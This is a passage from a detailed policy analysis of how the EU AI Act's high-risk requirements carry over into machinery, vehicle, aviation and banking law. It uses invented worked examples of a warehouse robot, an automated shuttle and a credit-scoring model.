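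The wording could also cause trouble later. The ordinary presumption covers only the requirements a standard covers, but Article 20(10) lacks this limit. Read literally, it could allow a machine that meets one or two AI Act standards to be presumed to comply with every AI requirement in Annex III. The preamble refers to standards "that cover the relevant essential requirements", which suggests that legislators did not intend this.

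It is also unclear when the interim arrangement ends. The article applies "until" there are machinery standards or specifications on high-risk AI, so the first one might end the presumption for data and human oversight even if it covers only logging. Ending the presumption one requirement at a time would be more sensible.

Manufacturers of Part B products can assess their own products only if they follow standards "specific to that category", and AI Act standards are general. When the Commission adds AI requirements to Annex III, a company selling a separate people detector may therefore need a notified body until a standard for such detectors covers AI. The UK government expects the existing assessment routes to remain, but the AI Act's guarantee that high-risk AI does not affect the choice of procedure applies only to Section A products. The Commission should address this when it drafts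 the requirements.

### A robot that detects people

An invented example is a robot that carries pallets through a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. It detects workers with cameras and a neural network, and brakes when a worker comes too close. The maker froze the network after training and built it into the robot.

Under section 3.3.3 of Annex III, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Workers share the floor with this robot, so it needs detection. The maker first has to work out how far away the robot must detect a person. If *v* is the robot's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its deceleration and *w* the speed of a person walking towards it, the minimum distance is:

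*vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

The first two terms give the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the person walks in that time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the robot travels 1.6 metres and the person walks 2.1 metres, so the robot must detect the person at least 3.7 metres away.

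The maker then runs 3,000 trials at that distance, and the robot detects the person every time. When a test produces no failures, the upper end of the 95 per cent range for the true failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, here 0.1 per cent. At that upper limit, a robot that meets 200 people a day would miss one person every five days. Not every miss would cause a collision, but the test alone does not show that the robot is safe enough. The maker could add a laser scanner that stops the robot regardless of the network's output, which would also help satisfy the rule that errors in the control logic must not create hazards.

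The table shows which of the maker's tests and records count under the existing rules and what the delegated acts could add.

| Test or record | Existing rule | Likely addition by August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a person at 3.7 metres and stops | Annex III, 3.3.3 | A maximum miss rate that the maker sets before testing |
| The same test with people who are crouching, in wheelchairs or partly hidden | Annex III, 3.3.3 | A check of the training images for missing groups |
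| A camera fails and the robot stops | Annex III, 1.2.1 and 1.4.3 | Probably nothing |
| Someone replaces the network's parameters and leaves a trace | Annex III, 1.1.9 | Protection against attacks specific to AI |
| A supervisor receives alerts and can stop the robot remotely | Annex III, 3.2.4 | Evidence that the supervisor does not rely on it too much |
| The robot records its braking decisions | Annex III, 1.2.1, if it is self-evolving | Logs that help the maker monitor the robot after sale |
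| The maker follows up accidents | Article 10(9), if the robot breaks the rules and is dangerous | A monitoring plan and reports of all serious incidents |

The existing law is stricter than it may seem in the second row. Section 3.3.3 requires devices intended to detect "any human" who could be at risk, so a maker that tests only upright adults already has too little evidence. The AI Act would add a duty to look for the cause of a failure in the training data, which could help the maker find the problem before the device fails to detect someone in a wheelchair.

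Collecting that evidence may be harder for a robot maker than for the maker of the scan reader. Pictures of wheelchair users can reveal information about their health. Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use sensitive data to look for bias, but it does not seem to apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The robot maker could avoid the problem by recruiting volunteers who give explicit consent.

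The records in the sixth row could cause a conflict. Under the existing rule, they are kept for one year "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies, while logs under the AI Act also help the provider monitor the system and find new risks. The Commission may only add requirements to Annex III, so it cannot delete "exclusively" and will have to write a separate logging requirement.

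The maker may also want to try the robot in a working warehouse before selling it. Since July 2026, member states may allow such trials for Section B products, but only after adopting a framework for them and notifying the Commission.

### What industry, safety specialists and workers have at stake

The Department for the Economy reports that industry has received the Digital Omnibus well. In two discussions in Belfast, the main concern was the complexity of following both the machinery regulation and the AI Act. However, the UK government held those discussions in 2025 and did not consult industry on the Digital Omnibus directly, so the discussions are better evidence of support for the Omnibus's aim than for its text.

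The UK government also expects few machines to be high-risk at present and describes the changes as preparation for a growing market. This makes the savings that DIGITALEUROPE claimed for a typical small manufacturer harder to believe, because a company whose machines contain no high-risk AI would have had no high-risk requirements to meet under the AI Act, so the transfer saves it nothing.

The number of high-risk machines could also change if the Commission revises Annex I. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by the association of construction equipment makers, describes a Commission study of accident data that could support such a revision. By April 2026 the researchers had collected and compared the data and were turning the legal risk criteria into measurable indicators. Accident data is more useful for assessing circular saws, which have a long accident record, than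 AI safety systems, which few factories have used. The regulation accounts for this by also allowing a category with a serious potential risk into Part A if the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain or it lacks suitable standards.

EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade in goods. The delegated acts that add AI requirements to that law will also apply there directly, although the AI Act itself is not in force there and the UK has not decided whether it should be. A robot sold in Belfast may therefore have to meet requirements taken from the AI Act.

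EUROGIP says the transfer is meant to reorganise the duties without removing them, but expects the effect to depend on the delegated acts. It also expects that manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, though products in Section A already go through a single combined assessment.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has also published a position on the Digital Omnibus. The transfer takes away a notice requirement for workers, a loss that is easy to overlook. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Without the transfer, this duty would have applied to AI in machines from August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect, and it would hardly fit into an annex on machine design.

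EU workplace safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, and member states may add rules to protect people who use machines. But unless a member state adds such a rule, an employer could consult its warehouse staff about new robots without telling them that the brakes rely on AI.

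## Vehicles: type approval and AI requirements still to be written

Cars have been in Section B of Annex I from the start, so the AI Act's requirements apply to cars only once the Commission writes those requirements into vehicle law. Legislators set no deadline for that, whereas the AI requirements for machinery have to apply by 2 August 2028.

ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport, lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties begin in August 2028. That date applies to products in Section A, which does not cover vehicles, so the deadline does not bind carmakers.

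### What "taken into account" obliges

Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act each add one sentence to EU vehicle law. Article 107 amends the general type-approval regulation, and its sentence applies when the Commission updates the list of technical rules that a vehicle must satisfy. Article 109 amends the regulation on general vehicle safety, and its sentence applies when the Commission sets detailed rules for automated vehicles. Both sentences say that if the rules cover AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The Digital Omnibus made both sentences apply from 27 July 2026.

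If the Commission revises the rules for driverless passenger shuttles, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, including the one to examine training data for bias. A court would probably expect the Commission to show that it had considered them and had a reason for leaving any out. But the Commission does not have to copy the training data requirement into the vehicle rules. It could conclude that tests of the finished shuttle make a check of the training data unnecessary, and the duty to take the requirement into account does not rule that out.

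The clauses leave a lot open:

- The Commission can decide when to revise the rules, or not to revise them at all. Rules that it adopted before July 2026 remain valid as they are.
- The clauses set no level of protection. For machinery, by contrast, the level has to be consistent with the AI Act.
- They cover only the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15. The AI Act's duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting are not included.
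- Article 109 covers automated vehicles only. Lane assistance, which leaves the driver in charge, comes under Article 107 at most.

Parliament also has little control over rules made under Article 109. The Commission adopts these as implementing acts, on which experts from the member states vote. Parliament cannot veto them, although it can veto delegated acts, the kind that Article 107 concerns.

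Another weakness is that a UN body in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), writes much of vehicle law. The EU uses its technical regulations for type approval. The governments in the Council of the EU decide how the EU votes there, and neither Article 107 nor Article 109 mentions that vote. By the time the Commission adds a UN regulation to the EU's list, the text is fixed. Taking the AI Act into account may then mean little more than deciding whether to add further EU requirements.

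### Trials on public roads

Article 60a is one of the few parts of the AI Act that apply directly to cars. It lets member states allow trials like the warehouse robot's. States can adopt the necessary framework alone or together, and the shuttle's maker would then agree a testing plan with the responsible authority. According to the definition Osborne Clarke reproduce, the plan describes the test's aims, methods, place, population and duration, and how the company will monitor it.

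The frameworks must include most of the AI Act's conditions for testing other high-risk systems. A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and qualified people must oversee it. Legislators left out the requirement to register tests in an EU database, so the public may find it harder to learn about them. They also left out the condition that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is sensible because some driving decisions, such as an emergency stop, can't be reversed.

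Participants must still give informed consent. A passenger can sign a form before boarding, but a pedestrian at a crossing cannot. If pedestrians count as participants, no company could lawfully run such a trial on an open street, so states will presumably require consent only from passengers and staff. States would then have to protect everyone else through speed limits, a safety driver or the choice of route.

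Sectoral rules still apply to the trial, but they "shall not affect the application of this Article to the extent necessary" to make the testing possible. This could allow a state to set aside a vehicle rule that obstructs a trial, though it is unclear how far the state may go.

The stated purpose of these trials is to check whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15, which carmakers do not yet have to meet. Article 60a also gives the results no status in type approval. The shuttle's maker can still use them as ordinary evidence if the version, the conditions and the acceptance limits match what the approval authority needs to assess.

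### The evidence behind an automated shuttle

Several sets of rules already apply to automated driving, whether or not the system uses AI.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and automated valet parking | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of the vehicle and of the maker's processes | Binding for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
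| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | Binding for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, at up to 130 kilometres per hour | On the list of possible amendments for June 2026 |
| New UN regulation on automated driving systems | Automated driving in general | WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026 |

The list of possible amendments comes from a paper by the Council of the EU for the June meeting of WP.29. Regulations 155 and 156 are not on the list.

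The shuttle falls under Regulation 2022/1426. The EU at first limited approvals under it to small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. In March 2025 the Commission announced plans to relax the limit, beginning with parking systems.

A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative safety target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Road tests alone cannot show that a new vehicle meets it. By the rule used for the warehouse robot (3 divided by the amount of testing), the shuttle's maker would need 30 million hours without a death, which would take a hundred shuttles running day and night about 34 years.

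The maker instead has to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Its main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers built it for. Narrower claims support the main one, for example that the shuttle stops safely if a sensor fails or that it detects cyclists in heavy rain. Each of these needs its own evidence.

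The authority, or a technical service working for it, also audits the company's safety management system. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or what the engineers did after the last near miss. An audit can reveal whether a company ignores warnings from its staff, but not whether the shuttle detects cyclists.

Track tests can show that, at least for a few scenarios. Regulation 157 has one of the clearest pass marks in this field. If a slower car cuts in front of an automated car, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as the time to collision exceeds

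*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the automated car is closing at 12 metres per second, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. With a gap of 17 metres it has to avoid the crash. With 15 metres, the regulation accepts that it may not be able to.

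Such a test is easy to repeat, and its result is hard to dispute. But the engineers know the formula in advance and can tune the system to it, and the test involves only one car cutting in on a dry track. Tests in real traffic include situations that nobody planned, such as a delivery van blocking half the lane, but few dangerous ones, because those are rare.

Simulation fills part of this gap. The maker can vary the speed, the light and the position of the van thousands of times in a night. But the maker first has to show that the simulator is credible by running the same scenario on the track and in simulation and comparing results, such as where the shuttle starts to brake. A simulator that matches the track in sunshine can still be wrong in rain. If its simulated camera images are too clear in rain, every rainy scenario has the same error, and running more of them does not help.

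After approval, the maker has to monitor the shuttles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. These reports are the only evidence from the shuttles' use at scale, and they arrive when the public is already exposed to the risk.

### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving in June. The first is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, including those in the EU. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, numbers it 185, still in brackets, and lists cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers among the vehicles covered. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries without type approval can also adopt.

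Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, while an AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more plausible for the UN regulation because the agreement behind it gives countries six months to object, and Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in June 2020, entered into force in January 2021.

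The new rules use the same kinds of evidence as Regulation 2022/1426. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, testing (virtual, track and real-world), a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. The emphasis differs from that of older vehicle rules. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

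That makes sense for a system that drives in open traffic, since no list of tests could cover open traffic. But it also gives the manufacturer more influence over its own examination, because the manufacturer writes the claims. An authority that receives a 2,000-page safety case needs reviewers who can spot missing claims. If the shuttle's maker never mentions how it chose its training images, a reviewer with a background in brakes may not think to ask. Draft guidance described on GlobalAutoRegs covers simulation, safety cases and reportable events, but adds no obligations.

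The required level of safety is also open to interpretation. UN News reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The shuttle may brake sooner than any human and still be worse at reading a police officer's hand signals. Whether the faster braking makes up for this depends on whether the authority compares overall crash rates or performance in each situation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the test as one of unreasonable risk, which would let an authority object to a single serious weakness even if the system performs well on average.

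The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). Older UN regulations also need changes, because many assume that someone is driving. By June 2026, expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

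### Four standards for four causes of danger

The approval rules describe what a manufacturer has to show. Companies mostly use international standards for the engineering, and each standard covers a different cause of danger.

| Standard | Cause of danger | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in the electronics or software | A camera cable breaks and the image freezes |
| ISO 21448 | A performance limit without any fault, or foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides a pedestrian |
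| ISO/SAE 21434 | A cyberattack | Someone breaks into the server that sends commands to the shuttle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses specific to AI | The network learned from images that contained almost no snow |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four and fits neural networks least well. It relies on engineers being able to specify what each part should do and then find deviations. But a network may overlook a pedestrian even when no part is broken and the code has no errors. ISO 21448 covers such cases by directing engineers to look for conditions that trigger bad behaviour and to reduce the number that remain undiscovered.

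ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it. It covers the choice and preparation of data, the testing of the trained model, the safety argument and monitoring in use, which makes it the closest of the four to Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act. It deals only with safety, so a company could follow it closely and never consider discrimination that causes no physical harm.

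None of the four gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because none is a harmonised standard under it. In type approval they are good supporting evidence, but the authority still has to be satisfied. There can also be gaps between them, where none covers a particular danger. An altered road sign, for example, involves an attacker but no break-in to the vehicle's computers.

### Which AI Act requirements have a counterpart

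The verdicts in this table are judgements about the shuttle, based on Regulation 2022/1426 and the UN rules. Ordinary driver assistance would often receive worse verdicts, because its approval can depend more on fixed tests.

| AI Act requirement | Counterpart in vehicle law | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risks to safety | Yes: safety case and safety management system | Little |
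| Article 9, risks to fundamental rights | None | An assessment of those risks |
| Article 10, testing data | Partial: tests must reflect the operational design domain | Results for different groups of people |
| Article 10, training data | No explicit one | Records of where the data came from, and a check for bias |
| Article 11, documentation | Partial: design and safety documents | A description of the data and the training |
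| Article 12, logs | Yes: data storage for automated driving | Little |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Partial: operating instructions | Accuracy figures and known weaknesses of the AI |
| Article 14, human oversight | Partial: rules on handing over control and on remote help | Evidence that a remote operator notices errors |
| Article 15, accuracy | Partial: behaviour of the whole vehicle | Accuracy measures for the AI itself |
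| Article 15, robustness | Yes: failures and the limits of the operating domain | Little |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | Partial: UN Regulation 155 | Protection against attacks specific to AI |

Most of the partial verdicts arise because vehicle law examines the behaviour of the complete vehicle, while the AI Act also requires evidence about the AI inside it. A good argument for the vehicle approach is that passengers care whether the shuttle hits someone. If a laser scanner catches every pedestrian that the camera network misses, the network's own error rate matters less.

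But a test of the whole shuttle can conceal how much it depends on the scanner. Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 50, but on a clean track the scanner detects every one it misses, so the shuttle always passes. When mud covers the scanner, the shuttle starts missing 1 pedestrian in 50, and the approval file contains no figure from which anyone could have predicted this. A separate test of the network would have been cheap by comparison, and it would also have helped show whether the network detects some pedestrians less reliably than others.

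If the Commission takes the AI Act's requirements into account, it has most to add on training data and fundamental rights. The shuttle's maker, like the maker of the scan reader, can prepare by keeping records of its training images now.

### Aviation has started writing its own rules

Civil aviation is also in Section B, and Article 108 of the AI Act uses the same phrase, "taken into account". In July 2026 legislators added that phrase to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, on pilots, flight operations, airports and air traffic controllers. This considerably widens the range of future rules in which the Commission has to consider AI, although the European Union called it a technical correction.

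The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had already begun this work, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. On its web page, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants the specifications to cover the areas named in Article 108 first, then other parts of aviation.

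EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person. One example is FOR-DEC AI, cockpit software that helps a crew compare options. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a finalist in an EASA competition. At Level 2 the AI can decide or act itself while a person oversees it. At Level 3 people play little or no part in real time. The proposal covers the first two levels. EASA explored Level 3 in a separate concept paper in June 2026, which is guidance and not a draft rule.

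The proposal's themes correspond fairly well to the AI Act:

- AI assurance includes data quality, testing, robustness and monitoring, much like Articles 9, 10 and 15.
- Explainability corresponds to Article 13.
- Human factors correspond to Article 14. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.
- Ethics includes fairness and non-discrimination. A slide by EASA's David Waller, Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links this part to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14, including the examination of data for bias.

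Car rules have no equivalent of that last theme. EASA is also stricter than the AI Act about systems that keep learning after sale, which the Act allows. *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, reports that EASA said it would not permit learning during operation in certified environments for now. Developers would retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change. EASA also plans initial limits on how critical a function AI may perform.

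The amount of evidence required depends on how much people rely on the AI. Software that marks cracks in photographs of an engine may need no qualification of its own if an inspector independently examines every photograph, but it does need qualification if the inspector looks only at the marked ones. Medical device law could use such a rule for radiologists who work with the scan reader.

Developers will find it hard to show that their data cover the whole operating domain. EASA's earlier guidance suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and checking that each contains enough data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* explains why this becomes a major engineering problem as the number of conditions grows. A camera system that recognises runways, with five ranges each for height, distance, sunlight and visibility, would have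 5⁴, or 625, boxes. With ten conditions there would be 5¹⁰, almost 10 million. If the developer wanted 60 images per box, enough to show a failure rate below about 5 per cent if none fail, it would need nearly 600 million images. Developers will have to argue that many boxes are impossible or behave alike, and EASA will have to check those arguments.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the plan. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Level 2 conflicts with the first demand because the AI may act before a person has decided anything. The association has pilots' jobs to protect, but its objection is also about safety. A pilot who only supervises may be slow to take over when the system fails, and EASA will have to show through its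 human factors rules that this risk is manageable.

The proposal is not yet law. The consultation closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, according to Ryan. A second proposal will link the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Until then, a company developing a runway camera can design to EASA's draft, but no aviation rule requires it to.

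## Finance: banking and insurance rules that replace some AI Act duties

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to some of banks' and insurers' models, whereas AI rules for aircraft makers must first be written into aviation law. Financial law already regulates how these firms manage their models, so legislators let it replace a few of the Act's duties.

### How the AI Act reaches a credit model

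Before the AI Act, no bank had to put a CE mark on a credit model or submit it to a notified body. Annex III of the Act now lists as high-risk AI that scores individuals' credit, along with AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A model that freezes an account over a suspicious transfer is therefore not high-risk under that entry, although a wrongly frozen account may hurt a customer more than a refused loan.

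A bank that develops a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. As provider, it has to write the technical file, sign the EU declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the model's documentation. But no notified body (an outside assessor) has to examine the model first, because Article 43(2) lets providers of credit and insurance models assess their own models. The Commission can change this through a delegated act, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment reduces risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

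AI is common in banks, but AI credit scoring seems to be much rarer. According to the European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92 per cent of EU banks were deploying AI of some kind. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter from the European Central Bank (ECB), reported a strong increase in banks' AI use between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring. The ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops on the subject with 13 banks (ECB, 2025). Ten of them used AI for credit scoring. These ten made up about 67 per cent of the large banks that had reported such systems in production, which implies that only about fifteen large banks had reported them.

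The number also depends on what counts as AI. Many banks score applicants with logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It is unclear whether this wording also excludes a credit score that is itself a logistic regression. In March 2026 the ECB proposed clarifying that such models should generally not be high-risk, because they are transparent and banks have long used them, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Legislators left the definition of an AI system unchanged that July. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that doubts remain where a bank combines statistical techniques with automated inference or decision-making, and that firms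 have to make cautious assumptions.

The ECB's transparency argument is only partly convincing. Using an applicant's postcode can disadvantage an ethnic group in a logistic regression just as it can in a neural network. The problem is easier to find in a logistic regression because a reviewer can read every weight, but this helps only if someone has a duty to check.

### What financial law replaces

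In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, five clauses of the AI Act adapt its duties for financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance.

| Clause | The bank's role | What changes | What the bank must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(4) | Provider | Following financial governance rules counts as having most of the quality management system | Manage the AI's risks, monitor it in use and report serious incidents |
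| Article 18(3) | Provider | The technical documentation becomes part of the bank's financial records | Write all of it |
| Article 19(2) | Provider | The logs become part of the same records | Keep the logs |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Following financial governance rules counts as monitoring the system | Suspend a system that may be dangerous and report serious incidents |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | The logs become part of the financial records | Keep the logs |

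Article 17 lists 13 aspects of a quality management system, and Article 17(4) treats ten of them as met for banks and insurers that comply with financial services rules. These ten include procedures for testing, managing data and deciding who is accountable. The requirements for the model in Articles 9 to 15 still apply. A bank therefore needs no separate AI Act procedure for labelling data, but it must still examine its training data for bias.

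The clause works well only if banks' governance covers AI in practice. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few examples in its workshops of firms that effectively applied data management standards and adjusted them to AI models. A bank with weak procedures for AI data could still meet this part of Article 17, unless the weakness also breaches banking law. As a partial safeguard, Article 17(4) says that harmonised standards "shall be taken into account", but it does not specify whether the bank or its supervisor must do this, or what should happen if the bank's governance falls short of the standard.

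Articles 18(3) and 19(2) change where the bank keeps its evidence but don't specify for how long, so the Act's ordinary periods presumably still apply. These are ten years for the documentation and normally at least six months for the logs.

The last cell for Article 26(5) rests on a narrow reading of the replacement clause, which mentions only "the monitoring obligation" although the first part of the paragraph contains several duties. If a bank discovers that a data error is making its model refuse creditworthy people, it should not assume that its governance rules also replace the duties to stop using the model and inform the authorities.

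A software company that sells a scoring model to a bank gets none of this relief unless EU financial law regulates the company's own governance. Without such regulation, the company needs the complete quality management system, even if the bank could have built an identical model itself.

Some AI Act duties have no substitute in financial law. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on their loans, and it must assign competent staff to oversee the system. It must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. Private companies that don't provide public services are mostly exempt from this assessment, but Article 27 includes those that use credit-scoring or life and health insurance models.

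### Two supervisors and a finding of no contradiction

In its opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus, the ECB (2026) stated that it does not need to apply the AI Act in its supervision. National market surveillance authorities do that. But the ECB judges whether the largest banks' governance complies with banking law, and under Article 17(4) their compliance with the AI Act depends on whether it does. If the ECB finds a bank's governance inadequate, the bank may also have lost its deemed compliance with Article 17, so the national authority needs to know about the finding.

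The ECB called for close coordination because some AI Act requirements may overlap with financial law or be met by complying with it. It also recommended an explicit legal basis for sharing information in both directions, according to iason. Without this, a bank might have to report the same problem twice, or one supervisor might never hear of it.

In November 2025, the EBA compared the AI Act with existing law for banks and payment firms and found no significant contradictions. Hogan Lovells cautions that this does not mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly, and that a firm that satisfies its banking supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act.

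The caution is justified, because a lack of contradiction between banking law and the AI Act does not mean a bank has evidence to reuse. Banking law may have no rule on the subject. Credit models are the best place to look for reusable evidence, because banks already test them heavily.

### What the ECB expects of machine learning

A bank holds capital to absorb losses on its loans. A bank that calculates the amount with its own models uses them to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would then lose. The ECB's revised guide to these models, published on 28 July 2025, was the first version to set out expectations for machine learning (ECB, 2025). A June 2026 update removed some material on estimating credit exposure but kept the machine-learning part, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

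According to that consultancy's summary, the bank must justify using a complex model and test it on loans not used in development, including loans from another period. Validators independent of the developers check whether the results stay stable when the model's settings or the random elements of its training change. The bank must also check the data for missing values and sources of bias, and keep enough detail to reproduce the model. It must explain the model's outputs in a way that suits each audience. If it uses a second model to produce the explanations, it must assess that model at least once a year.

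Much of this would help with Articles 10, 13 and 15 of the AI Act. However, the guide covers only models that banks use to calculate capital, so a lender that uses the standard regulatory percentages instead may have a scoring model that nobody has tested to these expectations.

Banking rules and the AI Act differ on how freely staff should be able to override a model. The ECB expects banks to limit, monitor and justify overrides, because arbitrary ones would make the model's estimates unreliable. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that staff be able to disregard or reverse the output whenever they need to. A bank can satisfy both by letting loan officers override the model and recording the reason each time. But if managers treat a low override rate as a target, staff may stop correcting the model's mistakes.

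### A credit model that passes its validation

In this invented example, a bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, meaning they fall more than 90 days behind on payments. Validators test the model on 10,000 loans from a later year.

They first check how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. If they randomly pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier 80 per cent of the time. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing would score 50 per cent. Banks often convert the AUC into the Gini coefficient, which here is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60.

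Capital calculations depend on the size of the model's estimates as well as their ranking. It predicted 320 defaults, 320 borrowers defaulted, and the validators approve the model.

The bank also wants to use the model to refuse applicants whose estimated risk is above 5 per cent. The 10,000 borrowers include 1,000 who had recently moved to the country and had short credit histories.

| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else | All |
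|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted defaults | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Actual defaults | 40 | 280 | 320 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 960 | 8,720 | 9,680 |
| Repaid, but above the 5 per cent limit | 288 (30%) | 872 (10%) | 1,160 (12%) |

The model overstates the risk of recent arrivals by half and slightly understates everyone else's. The errors cancel out, so the capital calculation for the whole group of loans is right. But the bank would refuse 30 per cent of the recent arrivals who would have repaid, compared with 10 per cent of the other applicants who would have repaid. The ranking test doesn't reveal this either, because even if the model doubled the estimated risk of every recent arrival, it would still rank them correctly among themselves, and they are too few to change the overall AUC much.

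Caution can make such errors worse. Banks add a margin of conservatism to their risk estimates when the underlying data are weak, which is prudent for capital because it leaves them with a larger cushion. But a bank that used these cautious estimates to decide on loans would refuse more people who could repay. Its data are likely to be weakest for people with short credit histories, so they would be most affected.

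The test also leaves out the people the bank had already turned down. All 10,000 borrowers received a loan under the old rules, so nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. This gap hardly matters for capital, since the bank cannot lose money on loans it never made, but it matters a great deal for the AI Act because the system will assess every applicant. To find out, the bank could approve a small random sample of people just above the limit and follow their payments, accepting some extra defaults.

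The verdicts below are judgements about how much of the validation file the bank can count toward the AI Act.

| What the bank has | Where it could count | Does it carry over? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and default predictions on later loans | Article 15, accuracy | Partly | Error rates at the refusal limit, for each relevant group |
| Stable results after retraining | Article 15, robustness | Mostly | Tests with wrong or incomplete applications |
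| Checks for missing values and sources of bias | Article 10, data | Partly | A check for unlawful discrimination, and data on refused applicants |
| Explanations for validators and managers | Article 13, information for deployers | Partly | Guidance that a loan officer can use on a single application |
| A record of overrides | Article 14, human oversight | Partly | Evidence that staff notice wrong refusals |
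| Governance and audit reports | Article 17, quality management | Yes, for ten of 13 aspects | Risk management, monitoring and incident reporting for the AI |
| No test of effects on applicants | Articles 9 and 27, fundamental rights | No | The whole assessment |

To fill the gap on oversight, the bank could give loan officers 200 old applications, including 40 that the model wrongly rated as too risky, and count how many of the 40 they approve. The override record can't replace this test, because a low number of overrides could mean either that the model is good or that nobody questions it.

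A refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused their application, while a model validator wants to know whether income and existing debt influence the estimates sensibly across all loans. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in decisions that significantly affect them. A chart of the model's most important variables would not be enough, because the variable that matters most overall may have played no part in the bank's decision to refuse that applicant.

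### Insurance models outside the high-risk class

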